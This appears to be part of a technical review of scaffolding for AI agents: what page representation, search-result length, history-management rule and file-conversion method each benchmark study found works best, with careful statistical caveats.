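Enomoto and colleagues ran their test on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on ServiceNow, which companies use for IT requests and similar paperwork. They used ten versions of each of WorkArena's 33 basic task types, 330 tasks in all. The agent might order a laptop from a catalogue, fill in a form, filter or sort a list, or read a chart. It saw only the current page and had 15 steps. GPT-5.1's input averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML.

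| Model | Success with the tree | Success with HTML | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | −5.2 |
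| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |

The larger differences are too big to be luck. If both views were equally good and each succeeded about half the time, two scores on 330 tasks would still differ by up to about 7.6 points in 95% of comparisons:

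$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{330}} \approx 0.076$$

The real margin of error is probably wider, because ten versions of one task type tend to succeed or fail together. Changes of five or six points are weak evidence on their own.

Enomoto and colleagues used commercial models to represent capable ones and open models to represent weaker ones, but their results don't quite fit that division. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same, 46.4% and 45.5%. Switching to HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 18.8 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 11.2. The commercial o3-mini also scored lower with HTML, which Enomoto and colleagues attributed to a limited ability to handle long inputs. Skill with long inputs seems to predict whether HTML helps better than general ability does, so a builder can't tell from an agent's score on short pages how it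 will handle long ones.

Extra reasoning helped the strong models use the extra text. When GPT-5.1 went from low to high effort, its score rose by 6.7 points with the tree and by 15.4 with HTML. The reverse was true of gpt-oss-20b, which gained 26.4 points with the tree but only 9.4 with the longer HTML, where it still did poorly.

At Anthropic's list price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the HTML input would cost about $0.45 per step and the tree about $0.054. Prompt caching saves little here, because each new page is new text. Paying about eight times as much for the gain may be worthwhile when a failed task loses someone half an hour, but wasteful when the agent can simply try again.

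### Tags or information

The two views differed in layout as well as content. The scaffold wrote the tree as indented lines and the HTML with opening and closing tags. A model trained on a lot of tagged text might have done better with HTML just because of the tags, so Enomoto and colleagues also tried a tree with tags and HTML with indentation.

GPT-5.1 still scored 13.3 points higher with HTML than with the tree when both had tags. Subtracting that gap gives 60.0% for the tagged tree, so tags alone raised its score by about four points over the indented tree. Both gpt-oss models also did slightly better with a tagged tree, and both still did much worse with HTML in either format.

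In the control, which used indentation on both sides, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.2% with HTML and 45.5% with the tree, a gap of nine tasks in 330. Its gain from HTML had shrunk from 11.2 points to 2.7. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from HTML whatever the format. Gemini did still score higher with HTML, but most of the benefit disappeared when the tags were removed. Their main finding still holds for GPT-5.1. Builders could also test adding tags to a tree, which takes far fewer tokens than sending the HTML.

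### Where the gains came from

HTML helped with only some kinds of work. With HTML, GPT-5.1 at high effort solved about 29 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks and ten more of the 40 chart-reading tasks, but did slightly worse on forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gains were more concentrated, with about 39 of its 48 additional successes coming from list filtering. Each task type has ten versions, so the 60 filtering tasks are variations on just six jobs in one program. The weaker gpt-oss-20b solved about 37 fewer of the 90 catalogue orders and 18 fewer of the 50 forms with HTML.

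The breakdown has an error for two of the Qwen models. Their losses by category add up to about 51 and 40 points, more than either model scored in total with the tree, but their overall scores fell by only 5.2 and 7.1.

To find out why HTML helped some models, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that Playwright refused to carry out. This count excludes clicks on working but wrong buttons. Two kinds of refusal stood out, one of which occurred when the model gave the number of an element that didn't exist. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with a small thinking budget made this mistake far more often. Gemini with a large budget mostly avoided it, and GPT-5.1 hardly changed. A page of 57,000 tokens contains many more element numbers that a model can confuse.

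In the other, something lay on top of the element and caught the click. All the models examined made fewer of these errors with HTML, and the strong models improved most. The HTML in these tests included each element's z-index, a style value that sets which element is on top when two overlap. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that strong models read this value and dealt with the covering element first. This fits the error counts, but it is a guess because they did not rerun the agents on HTML without z-index.

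If the tree's main defect is that it doesn't show which elements cover others, a scaffold could add that information without sending the HTML. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for desktop programs. It compares the current tree with the previous one. If the screen is otherwise the same, it treats newly added elements as a possible pop-up and scores them by role and wording, so a new dialog with an "OK" button counts as one. On a first visit, with no earlier tree to compare, it looks for words such as "cookie" and "accept". It lists the pop-up's elements under the heading "MODAL". It also merges duplicates, shortens paragraphs that don't mention the task's keywords and groups the remaining elements by screen region.

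On 358 tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop use, the labelled tree averaged 1,910 tokens, down from 8,758 for the ordinary tree. The success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized open model, rose from 15.6% to 20.7%. In one task, the agent had to get past a privacy notice on an airline's site. With the ordinary tree, it tried to change the departure airport behind the notice, but with the labelled tree, it set the two switches the notice required, confirmed and continued.

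The gain appeared only when all the steps ran together. When Takeshita and colleagues only removed redundant text, success stayed at 15.6%, and when they only labelled pop-ups, it was 13.4%. An existing shortening method, which used a small model to pick relevant lines, scored 15.1%. Some of the rules are specific to particular applications and were designed from 145 screens of the same kinds of program that appear in the test, so the rules may work less well elsewhere.

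### Adding a picture

A screenshot shows which elements cover others in far fewer tokens than HTML. In the April study, adding one to the tree took about 700 more tokens per step. GPT-5.1 gained 6.7 points from it at low effort and 3.9 at high effort, Gemini gained three to four, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.2. At low effort, GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with the tree and a screenshot, against 57.9% with HTML, while using about an eighth of the tokens. At high effort, HTML was well ahead, at 73.3% against 59.7%. A builder who limits reasoning to save time can therefore get most of HTML's benefit by adding a screenshot to the tree.

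*DSAgentBench* (2026) made the opposite change on data-science tasks, starting with a screenshot and adding the accessibility tree. Eight of nine models improved by one to seven points out of 100, while the ninth, OpenAI's computer-use model, lost three points.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 2,910 short tasks that each test a single part of a page, such as a date picker or a slider. In one condition, the agent got a screenshot and the tree and chose elements by number. In another, it got only the screenshot and gave coordinates.

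| Model | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% |

The tree greatly helped models that were poor at pointing and made little difference to the others. It changed how the agent acted as well as what it saw, so the figures don't separate the effect of seeing more from that of clicking more easily. The effect also depended on how cluttered the page was. GPT-5.4 did better with the screenshot alone on uncluttered pages (86.1% against 81.6%), but better with the tree on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%).

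More input is most clearly worthwhile when it contains information the agent can't get another way. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) identified 43 tasks that depend on the content of a recording or video. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14.0% of them from the page alone and 48.8% once it could request transcripts and video frames.

### Earlier pages as lists of changes

An agent can also see more by keeping pages it has already visited. In the April study, keeping four previous steps raised the success rate in all nine model settings. The study also tested nine previous steps and a shorter form of history that kept only the characters that had changed from one page to the next, which might be a few lines after a click that opens a menu. All these tests used the accessibility tree. The gains below are averages over the nine settings, and the token counts are for GPT-5.1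 at high effort.

| What the agent sees | Input tokens per step | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current page only | 6,720 | – |
| With the previous four steps in full | 26,184 | +3.8 |
| With the previous nine steps in full | 39,011 | +4.3 |
| With the previous nine steps as changes | 13,670 | +3.7 |

Full pages improved results in all nine settings, which is unlikely to be chance, although eight of the gains are small enough that each could be. The list of changes gave most of the benefit with about a third of the tokens, helping in eight settings and losing 0.3 points in the other. The clearest case against it is Gemini with a small thinking budget, which gained 10.9 points from full pages but only 4.8 from the list of changes. A model has to reconstruct the earlier page from scattered changes, and may fail to do so when it has little room to think.

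Other scaffolds keep more structured records of changes. The WebChallenger agent of Hwang and colleagues lists the elements in each section of a page and notes which ones a step added, removed or altered. When a drop-down menu opens, the scaffold reads the new options from the list of additions. Lists of results can be any length and repeat the same kind of entry, so the scaffold instead writes a new summary of them from a screenshot each time. The agent in *Probe to Act* (2026) inspects elements before acting and, for the last five steps, keeps a record of only those it inspected, used or chose to save. Its largest input was about 1.2 times that of an agent with no history, compared with about three times for an agent that kept full pages.

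Unrelated history can also seriously hurt an agent's performance. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and later finding restaurants near the same airport, and inserted logs of unrelated tasks between the parts. With 150,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% and o4-mini's from 46.2% to 21.2%. The agents mostly failed by repeating a useless action or working on the wrong site until they ran out of steps. Part of the drop comes from the set-up, which left the agent on the last unrelated task's site, so it first had to remember where to return. The models also date from early 2025.

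The two results are compatible because the April study kept only recent steps of the same task, and none of its runs went past 15 steps. It can't show what happens over a hundred. Gaur and Lane's design is meant for runs that long. A separate model call reads the whole page and returns the relevant elements, and the scaffold repeats that call only when the address changes, a menu or dialog appears, an action fails or the page changes by itself. Between those events, the main model carries out its plan without reading the page again. This would save tokens without hiding changes from the main model, provided the scaffold detects every change that matters.

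### Which parts of a page the agent needs

Comparing ways to shorten a page is slow because every method needs complete runs. Enomoto and colleagues needed 232 hours of running time to test 11 methods in 32 settings on only 33 tasks. Their May 2026 follow-up study offers a faster test.

It builds on the earlier deletion experiments, which used successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1. The researchers deleted only pieces that the agent had listed as mattering to its action, and narrowed each list to the smallest set whose removal still made the agent fail. On WorkArena, these sets averaged 1.9 pieces.

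A method's coverage is then the share of cases in which the shortened page keeps the whole set:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases in which every necessary piece survives}}{\text{all cases}}$$

A program can calculate coverage without running an agent. Scoring all 32 settings on WorkArena took 48 minutes, and the ranking closely matched the one from complete runs (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 means the same order). On WebLinx, where the agent predicts single actions on saved pages, the correlation was 0.71. Coverage only works for methods that delete parts of a page, not for methods that summarize it.

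When a page had to be cut heavily, methods that asked a model what to keep preserved more of the necessary pieces than methods that ranked elements by similarity to the task, but they were too slow to be useful. On WorkArena, a step with a version of FocusAgent's method took 210.5 seconds, more than three times as long as with the full HTML.

The tuned pruning program from the earlier section avoided this problem. It made each step 2.2 times faster because the main model had less to read and needed 11.7 seconds instead of 47.3. The agent's success rate fell from 48.5% to 40.9%, but with only 33 tasks, each run twice, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 23 points to a gain of six. On WebLinx, the loss from 14.4% to 12.7% was small but statistically significant.

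If both agents take the same number of steps, the one that sees pruned pages still needs about 45% less time per successful task. This favours pruning when failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

Two cases show what the program learned. In one, the agent had to set a user's date format to "dd/MM/yyyy". A word-matching method dropped that option even when it kept 500 elements, because the option shares no word with the task. The program keeps every option in a drop-down list, so it kept this one. In the other, the agent had to choose "assignment group" in a list filter. The program had stripped every element's `class` attribute, which holds the names developers use to apply styles, and the agent clicked the wrong control. Deleting the class names of one neighbouring drop-down list was enough to cause the failure.

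The second case suggests a different reason why HTML helped in April. Filtering tasks accounted for much of the gain, and the filtering task here depended on class names, which the accessibility tree leaves out. In the ablation on WorkArena, the attributes that mattered most were `value`, `id`, `class`, `selected` and `onclick`, but not `style`, where pages often set stacking order. This is only a hint, because the candidate attributes came from what the agents reported using, and an agent may not mention a background clue such as which element is on top.

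The follow-up also makes the difference between strong and weak models less clear. Its agents ran on two newer open models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, and the full HTML gave the highest success rate of all 32 settings. In April, open models had mostly done worse with HTML. The follow-up didn't test the accessibility tree itself, so the newer models might have done even better with it, but at least some open models can now handle long HTML.

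### What would settle it

The first study by Enomoto and colleagues uses only ServiceNow, and the second relies heavily on it. Page length varies widely between sites and between versions of the same site. In *TimeWarp*, the accessibility tree of one shop grew from 769 to 3,069 tokens between an old and a modern design, while the wiki's tree took more than 21,000 tokens in every version. Tree quality also varies. *Region4Web* notes that WebArena's sites expose their accessibility data consistently and that real sites may not.

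Newer benchmarks don't settle which view of the page works best. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with the tree alone and with added screenshots, but success was close to zero for most agents, so the results don't show which setup is better. ComponentBench's matched comparisons don't include HTML. WebArena-Pro tested GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn, and both solved 62.3% of its tasks, but it didn't compare HTML with the tree either. These models may need neither, since the best models scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's office tasks from screenshots alone.

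WebArena-Pro would be a good place for the missing experiment. It has 300 different tasks on 20 self-hosted sites and resets each site before every task. The same agent would attempt each task with several versions of the page, at low and high reasoning effort:

| Version of the page | What a better score than the plain tree would show |
| --- | --- |
| Tree with opening and closing tags | The format helps |
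| Tree that marks which elements are covered | Stacking order explains at least part of HTML's advantage |
| Tree with `id` and `class` names added | Developers' names explain at least part of it |
| Tree with a screenshot | A picture can stand in for layout data |
| Full HTML | The advantage holds beyond ServiceNow |

Detecting a five-point effect would take several runs of each version, because with 300 tasks and success near 60%, two scores can differ by about eight points by chance. The cost is modest for the field. Kerboua and colleagues paid $166 for a full pass with GPT 6.1 Sol and $386 with Claude Opus 5.5, though the HTML version would cost several times more.

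## How much text should a search or a page visit return?

An agent that only searches and reads fills its context window mainly with search results and pages, so its builder has to decide how much text each tool returns. Search engines match queries best against long passages. For example, a history of the New York Public Library quotes an author saying she wouldn't have started a book if the library hadn't opened its Frederick Lewis Allen Room. The quotation names neither the author nor the book, so a search engine that compared queries with single sentences would probably miss it in a search for "Betty Friedan introduction room". The lines just before it name Friedan and *The Feminine Mystique*, so the whole passage matches well.

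The model needs only that one sentence, but in most scaffolds everything a search returns stays in the input for the rest of the run. If each query returns ten passages of 1,000 tokens, thirty queries add 300,000 tokens. Builders either shorten the text before it reaches the model or delete it afterwards.

### BrowseComp and its variants

Most of the evidence comes from BrowseComp, a set of questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Each question describes a short answer through vague clues. One asks which room an author credited in the introduction to a bestseller, but reveals little about the author beyond details such as being the oldest of three children and coming from a landlocked state. Models can rarely answer such questions from memory. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that the Tongyi team's research model got 4.6% right without tools.

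BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of BrowseComp's questions and gives every agent the same 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but don't help. Other versions change the collection, the language or the task.

| Test | Questions | What the agent searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | The live web |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | The live web, in Chinese |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | About 100,000 web documents |
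| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | About 6 million Wikipedia articles |
| BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix | 57 | About 553 million web documents |

*HyperBrowseComp* (2026) adds more languages and images. *TrajLong* (2026) uses BrowseCompLong, which puts the web pages in the prompt and so tests reading without searching.

Scores have risen quickly. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) listed 51.5% on BrowseComp for OpenAI's Deep Research product and at most 17.2% for earlier agents built on open models. In the OpenSAC tests of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 85% on a sample of 169 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.4 has reached 94.9% with the CORE scaffold. BrowseComp scores from different companies are hard to compare, and *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, cautions that the scores in its own table come from different scaffolds.

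### Searching long passages and returning short ones

CORE, built at Qualcomm, searches over long passages but shows the agent only a short piece of each. Before any search, a program cuts every document into passages of up to 1,024 tokens, with 256 tokens of overlap between neighbours. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When the agent searches, the scaffold adds to the query any reasoning the agent wrote in the same turn, then retrieves the 300 passages whose vectors are closest to the query's.

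A second model, the reranker, then compares the query with each of those passages token by token. It has a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for every query token and a vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ for every passage token. The score of a passage $p$ for a query $q$ is

$$s(q,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_q} \max_{1 \le j \le l_p} \mathbf{h}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $l_q$ and $l_p$ are the numbers of tokens. Each query token looks for its best match anywhere in the passage, and the score adds up those matches. The scaffold keeps the ten best passages, with no more than one per document if there are enough documents.

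It then divides each of the ten into about 20 overlapping segments of roughly 100 tokens and scores each segment separately with the same formula. The highest-scoring segment becomes the snippet the agent sees. This step needs no further model run because the reranker has already compared every pair of tokens.

The agent can ask for more text by naming one or more documents and a goal. The scaffold then returns the passage closest to that goal and a neighbouring passage, up to about 1,800 tokens of original text. If a later search finds a snippet the agent has already seen, the scaffold shows the document's title and a note instead of the text. The scaffold never edits earlier results, so prompt caching still works.

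When answering the question about the author's room, GPT-5.4 found two documents about Betty Friedan on its sixth turn and confirmed most of the clues by reading them. Another search returned a snippet from the history of the library, containing the best-matching 100 tokens. The snippet mentioned Friedan's introduction but ended just before the name of the room. The agent had to use the second tool to get more of that document, where it found the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

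Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with the Tongyi and OpenResearcher scaffolds, using the same vector index for all three. Tongyi's search returned up to 512 tokens from the start of each passage, and its visit tool had GPT-5.1 read and summarise documents. OpenResearcher's search returned previews of at most 180 characters, and the agent read on with open and find. These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus:

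| Agent model | Scaffold | Correct answers | Searches per question | Tokens per search | Peak context (tokens) | Evidence recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi | 84.70% | 4.5 | 26,300 | 93,500 | 81.53% |
| | OpenResearcher | 91.45% | 12.1 | 3,700 | 35,300 | 89.55% |
| | CORE | 94.94% | 16.8 | 3,400 | 42,700 | 94.47% |
| Tongyi, 30 billion parameters | Tongyi | 65.66% | 5.2 | 15,300 | 80,800 | 68.74% |
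| | OpenResearcher | 79.88% | 20.6 | 1,400 | 41,900 | 83.99% |
| | CORE | 80.12% | 19.6 | 1,700 | 43,500 | 85.38% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | Tongyi | 77.71% | 3.7 | 20,800 | 68,300 | 71.53% |
| | OpenResearcher | 80.72% | 6.0 | 3,000 | 27,100 | 75.77% |
| | CORE | 87.11% | 5.1 | 3,700 | 25,200 | 83.17% |

Evidence recall is the share of the documents marked as relevant that the agent retrieved. Peak context is the largest input in a run, reported as the median over questions. One search can contain several queries. Tokens per search leaves out whatever the agent read afterwards.

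The Tongyi scaffold returned five to ten times as much text per search as OpenResearcher and had the lowest accuracy with every model, including Tongyi's own. Its agents also searched less. However, the length of the text may not be the only reason for the low accuracy, because the scaffold returned the openings of passages, which often aren't the parts that match the query.

CORE and OpenResearcher returned similar amounts of text, so length doesn't explain CORE's lead. CORE chose its text better, and its reranker gave it a better search engine. Out of 830 questions, it led by 29 with GPT-5.4 and 53 with Qwen3.8, but by only two with the Tongyi model.

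On the larger collections, GPT-5.4 with CORE answered 51.3% of the Wikipedia questions, against 42.7% with OpenResearcher and 30.2% with Tongyi's scaffold, and 68.4% of the ClimbMix questions, against 56.1% and 50.9%. Vuong and colleagues conclude that CORE's advantage grows with the size of the collection. That may be right, but ClimbMix has only 57 questions, so CORE's 12-point lead over OpenResearcher is a difference of seven questions. With Qwen3.8, Tongyi's scaffold answered six more of the ClimbMix questions than OpenResearcher, reversing their order with GPT-5.4.

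They also removed CORE's parts one at a time, with the Tongyi model on BrowseComp-Plus:

| What the agent has | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No tools | 4.58% |
| Vector search alone | 62.61% |
| Vector search, reranking and snippets | 70.84% |
| All of CORE, with requests for more text and no repeats | 80.12% |

The last step added 9.3 points, but it combines two features that weren't tested separately. Most of the gain probably comes from letting the model request more text. The same model scored 79.9% with OpenResearcher's tiny previews and tools for reading further, compared with 70.8% with CORE's well-chosen snippets and no way to read further. For this model, at least, being able to go back to a document mattered more than getting the best snippet first.

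### Summaries against the original text

Many scaffolds have a model summarise each page. In *SimpleSearch-VL*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images and summarises the pages it visits without using a second model.

The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 69.8% over four tests when it wrote its own summaries, 67.9% with a separate summariser of the same size, and 67.2% with a 30-billion-parameter summariser. These gaps are weak evidence that the agent's own summaries are better. Three of the four tests used samples of 100 questions, and most of the difference came from five questions on one test and three to six on another. The agent had also trained on its own summaries, which gave them an advantage.

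The time saving is easier to trust. With two machines, running the agent on both took 358 seconds, 28.5% less than running the agent on one and a separate summariser on the other. The larger summariser brought no improvement, so a bigger model may not write more useful summaries.

A summary can also remove the detail that the question asks for. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that scientists at Leipzig run on their own computers to answer questions from scientific papers. An early version summarised each retrieved passage to save tokens, but the summaries left out numbers needed to answer the questions. Because this information was missing, the answering model declined to answer more often, but it didn't give more wrong answers.

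When Fischer and colleagues supplied the full text, accuracy reached 82%. The reading tool they then built scored 86.4%, up from 49.7% for the old method. The new tool has other safeguards, such as having to quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none, so dropping the summaries may not account for the whole gain.

Munin still keeps papers out of the main agent's history. A separate model call takes in the question and the whole paper, usually 15,000 to 35,000 tokens, and returns a short answer with a quotation from the paper. This is similar to a visit tool that takes a goal. The new version answers from the complete text, whereas the old one shortened the passages first. In about 9% of the answers it gave, the tool quoted a genuine sentence but misread it.

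A summary is therefore safest when the agent already knows exactly what it wants from a page, such as the sample size in a trial. Early in a BrowseComp question, the agent often doesn't know which details it will need. An author's home state may seem minor until a later clue makes it decisive, and a summary written for another goal will probably omit it. At that stage, it is better to return original sentences from the page and let the agent ask for more. Neither study tested one agent on the same pages as raw text, as its own summaries and as another model's summaries, which would measure how much information each method loses.

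### How much the search engine matters

Few studies change only the search engine. Fischer and colleagues came close when they replaced the model that turns papers and queries into vectors. The share of relevant papers that appeared in the top ten results rose from 44% to 73%, but answer accuracy rose by only 7.5 points over the same period. The right paper had usually been among the candidates already, so they stopped tuning the search and worked on reading instead.

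Vuong and colleagues made an even narrower change, running the Tongyi scaffold on BrowseComp-Plus with one vector per document and then with one per passage. Accuracy was 63.1% with documents and 65.7% with passages, a difference of 21 questions out of 830 that could be due to chance. The reranking step in CORE brought a clearer gain of 8.2 points, but it also changed how much text the agent saw.

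These results suggest that a better search engine helps until the agent receives the right document, and that performance is then limited by how well the agent reads it. This fits the earlier test by Qian and colleagues, in which the search pipeline often found the right page but left out the passage with the answer.

The search engine should matter more in large collections. With CORE, GPT-5.4 retrieved 94% of the relevant documents on BrowseComp-Plus but 58% on the Wikipedia version. The Wikipedia questions are different, so the size of the collection may not be the only reason. The share of relevant documents retrieved is harder to interpret on ClimbMix, where many documents state the same facts. GPT-5.4 answered 68% of the questions there after retrieving only 20% of the documents marked as relevant.

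Access to more sources can also help. Munin's own collection held all its source papers, yet letting the agent also search scholarly databases and the web raised accuracy by 17 to 21 points with two Qwen models and by 8 with gpt-oss-20b. By contrast, putting the top five search results in front of each question made all three models less accurate than with no documents. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to passages without the answer, which misdirected the models and made them less likely to rely on what they already knew. An agent that can search again depends less on the first results.

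### What to do with old results

Even short results add up over a long run, so builders need a rule for what to do with old ones. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, tested three rules on expense reports in Microsoft's accounting software. A GPT-5 agent had to split 50 hotel bills into separate charges, and a task counted as complete only if the unallocated amount was exactly zero. Each tool call returned a snapshot of the form, 500 to 3,000 tokens long.

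| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed | Tokens for 50 tasks | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.6 hours |
| The last five tool calls | 79.0% | 535,000 | 5.4 hours |
| The last five and a summary of the three before them | 91.6% | 553,000 | 5.8 hours |

These are averages over five runs. The margins of error of the first two completion rates overlap slightly, but the third rate is clearly higher.

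The failures show why the summary helped. With the full history, the agent failed in 73 of 250 attempts, and in 34 of those it relied on an outdated snapshot, for example by adding a room charge that was already on the form. With only the last five calls, that error occurred six times, but the agent stopped too early 18 times, up from nine, because it could no longer see the remaining balance. With a short summary listing the forms it had opened and the amounts it had entered, it stopped too early three times and failed 21 times in total.

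The exact settings mattered less. Keeping ten calls instead of five gained one point but used 53% more tokens, and summarising everything that had been deleted did no better than summarising the last three calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain, completing 88.0% of the tasks with everything kept, 92.0% with the last five calls and 94.5% with the summary added. Keeping only the last five calls cut its tokens by 39% but lengthened its runs from 6.2 hours to 10.7. Lost prompt caching could explain this, but the study doesn't give a cause.

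When an agent is researching a question, a page it read fifty steps ago is usually still accurate and may hold one of the clues, whereas an old snapshot of a form is wrong once the form changes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026), a report on a Chinese company's open model, is therefore more directly relevant to search agents. StepFun tried several ways of handling the history on 200 BrowseComp questions.

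| Method | Correct answers | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No management | 49.5% | 86 |
| Summarise the history | 57.0% | 131 |
| Keep the first part and the latest steps | 58.0% | 244 |
| Discard everything and start again | 66.0% | 302 |
| Have a lead agent send out helper agents | 68.5% | 721 |

Under the discard rule, the scaffold deletes the whole history when it passes a set length, and the agent starts again with only the question. On 200 questions, this scored 16.5 points higher than no management, far more than chance would explain. It also scored eight points higher than keeping the first and latest steps, but that lead is less certain. With the same rule, the model scored 69.0% on all of BrowseComp.

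According to StepFun, discarding gives the agent repeated attempts, each free of earlier mistakes, until it finds an answer it can confirm. The methods that took more steps were also more accurate, so it's unclear from the table whether the improvement came from better memory or more work. A fairer comparison would run the unmanaged agent three times on each question, then add a final step to choose among its answers.

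IterResearch (Chen and colleagues) offers a middle course. Like the Tongyi mode described earlier, it rebuilds the input at every step around a running report. An agent trained to work this way scored 37.3% on BrowseComp with a 40,000-token window, while one trained on the same data to keep its whole history scored 25.4% with a 64,000-token window. The method also raised the scores of models with no special training, o3's by 12.7 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 19.2.

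IterResearch agents can run for many steps because their input doesn't grow. On 200 questions, Chen and colleagues raised the step limit from two to 2,048, and accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%.) The average run at the highest limit used only about 80 steps, so a few long searches needed most of the extra steps.

These comparisons all involve context windows of 256,000 tokens or less. An agent with a million-token window would reach the limit much later. Short search results also reduce the need for a rule about deleting text. CORE deletes nothing, and GPT-5.4 reached its 94.9% with a median peak of about 43,000 tokens, but its peak on the Wikipedia questions was 257,000.

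The best rule therefore depends on how much of its earlier work the agent still needs. To fill in a form, it needs the current state and a short list of what it has done, so a few recent calls and a summary work well. Discarding everything works well for a question with one short answer that the agent can check when it finds it, provided the builder can pay for several hundred steps. It works poorly for filling in a table of 200 rows, because each restart would lose the finished rows unless the agent had saved them to a file. A running report or the searchable log that Yang and colleagues tested would suit such a table better.

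Builders who discard the history do so at different token limits. *ClueFlow* (2026) sets the limit at 64,000 tokens, StepFun at 72,000 for BrowseComp and 41,000 for the Chinese version, and *Jais 3* at 95,000. ClueFlow also has a hybrid that collapses all but the last five results and discards the tool history only if the input is still too long.

To decide between the rules, researchers need to apply them to the same history. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) stops a long run at a fixed point, has different models shorten what the agent has seen so far, and then continues from each shortened version. One case is a BrowseComp question that originally took 194 actions. The testers stopped the run after 145, when the history held about 703,000 characters, nearly all of them search results. The shortened versions had between 10,700 and 69,700 characters. About 92% of the continuations found the answer,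 and the successful ones typically took 14 more actions, compared with 49 in the original run. At least for this question, an agent could usually still find the answer after its history was shortened by 90%.

A full test would add the discard rule and the running report to this design and give every method the same total number of tokens, so that extra attempts count against that total. It should also keep the search engine fixed, as *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) does by giving two agents the same keyword search and the same 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Half of the tasks should ask for long lists instead of single answers, because BrowseComp's short answers favour starting again.

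## How should an agent read a PDF, a spreadsheet or a slide deck?

A web page is mostly text already, so a builder's main decision is how much of it to return. With a PDF or an Excel workbook, the scaffold first has to convert the file into a form the model can read, and any conversion can lose information. In the football example, reducing attendance.xlsx to eight numbers was enough, but it would not have been if the club had shaded two cells grey to mark matches played with one stand closed.

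### From file to observation

A file arrives as an attachment to the user's message or as a download during the run. The scaffold saves it where the tools can read it and gives the model the filename.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a single tool for reading files, `parse_file`, which accepts PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and plain text files, ZIP archives, and MP3 and MP4 recordings. Its only argument is a list of file names. Unlike the visit tool, it takes no goal, so the model can't specify that it needs page 40, the second sheet or the cell colours. The scaffold has to detect each file's type, choose a converter and determine how much to return.

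A file's name is unreliable evidence of its type. A download address may end in `?id=812`, and a site that requires a login may send an HTML page named report.pdf. The file's first bytes are better evidence, because a PDF normally begins with `%PDF`. But current Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are all ZIP archives that begin with the same bytes, so the scaffold has to look inside to tell them apart.

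MarkItDown, Microsoft's free file converter, identifies a file's type from its extension, the type the web server reported, and a guess from Magika, a program that classifies files by their content. When a developer's hint disagrees with the content, MarkItDown may try two types, according to K-Dense, a company that publishes instructions for AI agents. K-Dense checked its MarkItDown guide against the source code in July 2026.

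The converted text may be too long to return all at once. A single research paper in PDF can nearly fill the Tongyi agent's context window. Some scaffolds return the text one part at a time, while others save it as a file that the agent can search, like the working files described in the section on code.

### Text, pictures or code

Many scaffolds convert every file to Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and tables. MarkItDown does this for Word, PowerPoint, Excel, PDF and other formats. It turns each worksheet into a table and includes the speaker notes under each slide. For a photograph, it returns little more than the camera's metadata unless the developer connects a vision model. For a recording, it sends the audio to Google's speech service and returns a transcript without timestamps or speakers' names.

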